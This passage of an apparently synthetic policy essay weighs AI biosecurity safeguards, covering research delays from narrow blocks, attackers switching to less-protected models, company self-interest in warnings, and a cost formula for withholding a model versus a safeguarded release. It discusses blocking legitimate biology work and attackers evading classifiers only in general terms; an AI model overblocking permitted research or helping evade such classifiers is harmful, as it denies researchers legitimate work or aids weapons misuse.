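Delayed research is a weaker argument against narrow safeguards than against broad ones. Few cancer researchers need the detailed weapons help that narrow safeguards block, and those whose work comes close to it can apply for trusted access or use a less capable model. The safeguards delay research only to the extent that the blocked model would have been more useful than those alternatives, which may not be much. But nobody has measured this delay, and a developer that ignores it will overestimate the net benefit of its safeguards.

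Attackers have alternatives too. If an equally capable model is available without safeguards, blocking requests on this one may prevent very little, and e falls towards zero. But if every company followed this reasoning, no model would have safeguards. If there were five equally capable models and attackers always found the least protected one, the first four companies to add safeguards would achieve nothing, and almost all the benefit would come when the fifth added them. Each company could truthfully say that its own safeguards were useless unless the others acted.

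Not every attacker will switch to the model with the weakest safeguards. Some won't know which model that is, and some will lack the equipment or skill to run a large open-weight model. The availability of other models also reduces the harm that precaution does to research, since an honest biologist can switch as easily as an attacker can. Anyone who counts these alternatives when estimating what safeguards prevent should also count them when estimating what research is lost.

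### Do the warnings serve the companies?

A company that warns its model might help build a weapon also advertises the model's capabilities. It may also benefit from regulation if it is large enough to afford rules that would ruin a small company or a developer of open-weight models. In an older example from Sunstein, European farmers invoked precaution against genetically modified crops, which their American competitors were much more likely to grow.

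The suspicion is reasonable but proves little about the danger. Farmers with an interest in a ban could still have been right about the crops. The other side has interests too. Several researchers behind *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* worked at Cohere or Mistral, companies that develop language models and would have to comply with stricter rules. Their criticism of the early studies was still sound, and readers can check it without knowing who paid them.

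A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its sincerity than its statements. Anthropic's biology classifiers annoyed customers and gave competitors a selling point, so its warnings were not free publicity. This doesn't fully answer the charge of self-interest, because a company might accept such losses in the hope of rules that hurt its rivals more. Safeguards on a company's own service are weak evidence of its motives for seeking laws that bind everyone else.

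The surest way to reduce the problem is to have people with no stake in the result judge the evidence. SecureBio, RAND and the Forecasting Research Institute already do part of this work, though they often depend on developers for access. The Wingspread group said that the proponent of an activity should bear the burden of proof, in a process open to the people at risk. A company that both supplies the evidence and judges it gives sceptics and worried critics the same reason to distrust it.

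### The case for withholding

Other critics think precautionary releases are not cautious enough. They ask why a company should release a model at all if it can't rule out that the model would help someone kill 100,000 people. The calculation so far doesn't address this question, because it assumes the release and covers only whether to add safeguards.

The missing comparison is easy to add. Let B be the benefit of an unrestricted public release. Safeguards reduce that benefit by C and leave part of the danger in place. Withholding is then better than a safeguarded release when

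p × H × (1 − e) + C > B

In the original example, the remaining danger is 0.3 × 950 × 0.105, or about 30 expected deaths a year. At $10 million per death, that is $300 million. If the safeguards prevented only half the harm, the totals would be about 143 deaths and $1.4 billion a year. The case for withholding therefore depends heavily on how well the safeguards work. Developers know this only roughly and have been wrong before, as Anthropic was about its contractors' traffic.

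The company collects the revenue from a release, while the public bears most of the remaining danger. A company that gives full weight to its own profits but less to other people's risks will release too often, even if its estimates are honest. Critics therefore have good reason to want someone outside the company to be able to block a release.

Developers can withhold a model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But this denies the model to people working on vaccines and outbreak detection, and the safety benefit may last only until a less careful competitor releases something similar.

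Withholding a model also does little to prevent theft, because a thief can steal the weights as soon as training ends. Keeping Mythos 5 from the public, for example, would not have protected it from a determined state. Critics who worry mainly about states should therefore ask for stronger security before a company trains such a model, which would demand more of the company than delaying the launch.

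A company can guard against ordinary misuse by withholding part of a model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, which came close to withholding the model from biologists while releasing it to everyone else. Anyone who thinks Anthropic should have withheld the whole model has to argue that attackers could get past the block often enough for the harm to outweigh the benefits of the model's other uses. No miss rate for the biology classifiers has been published, so neither side can show that it is right.
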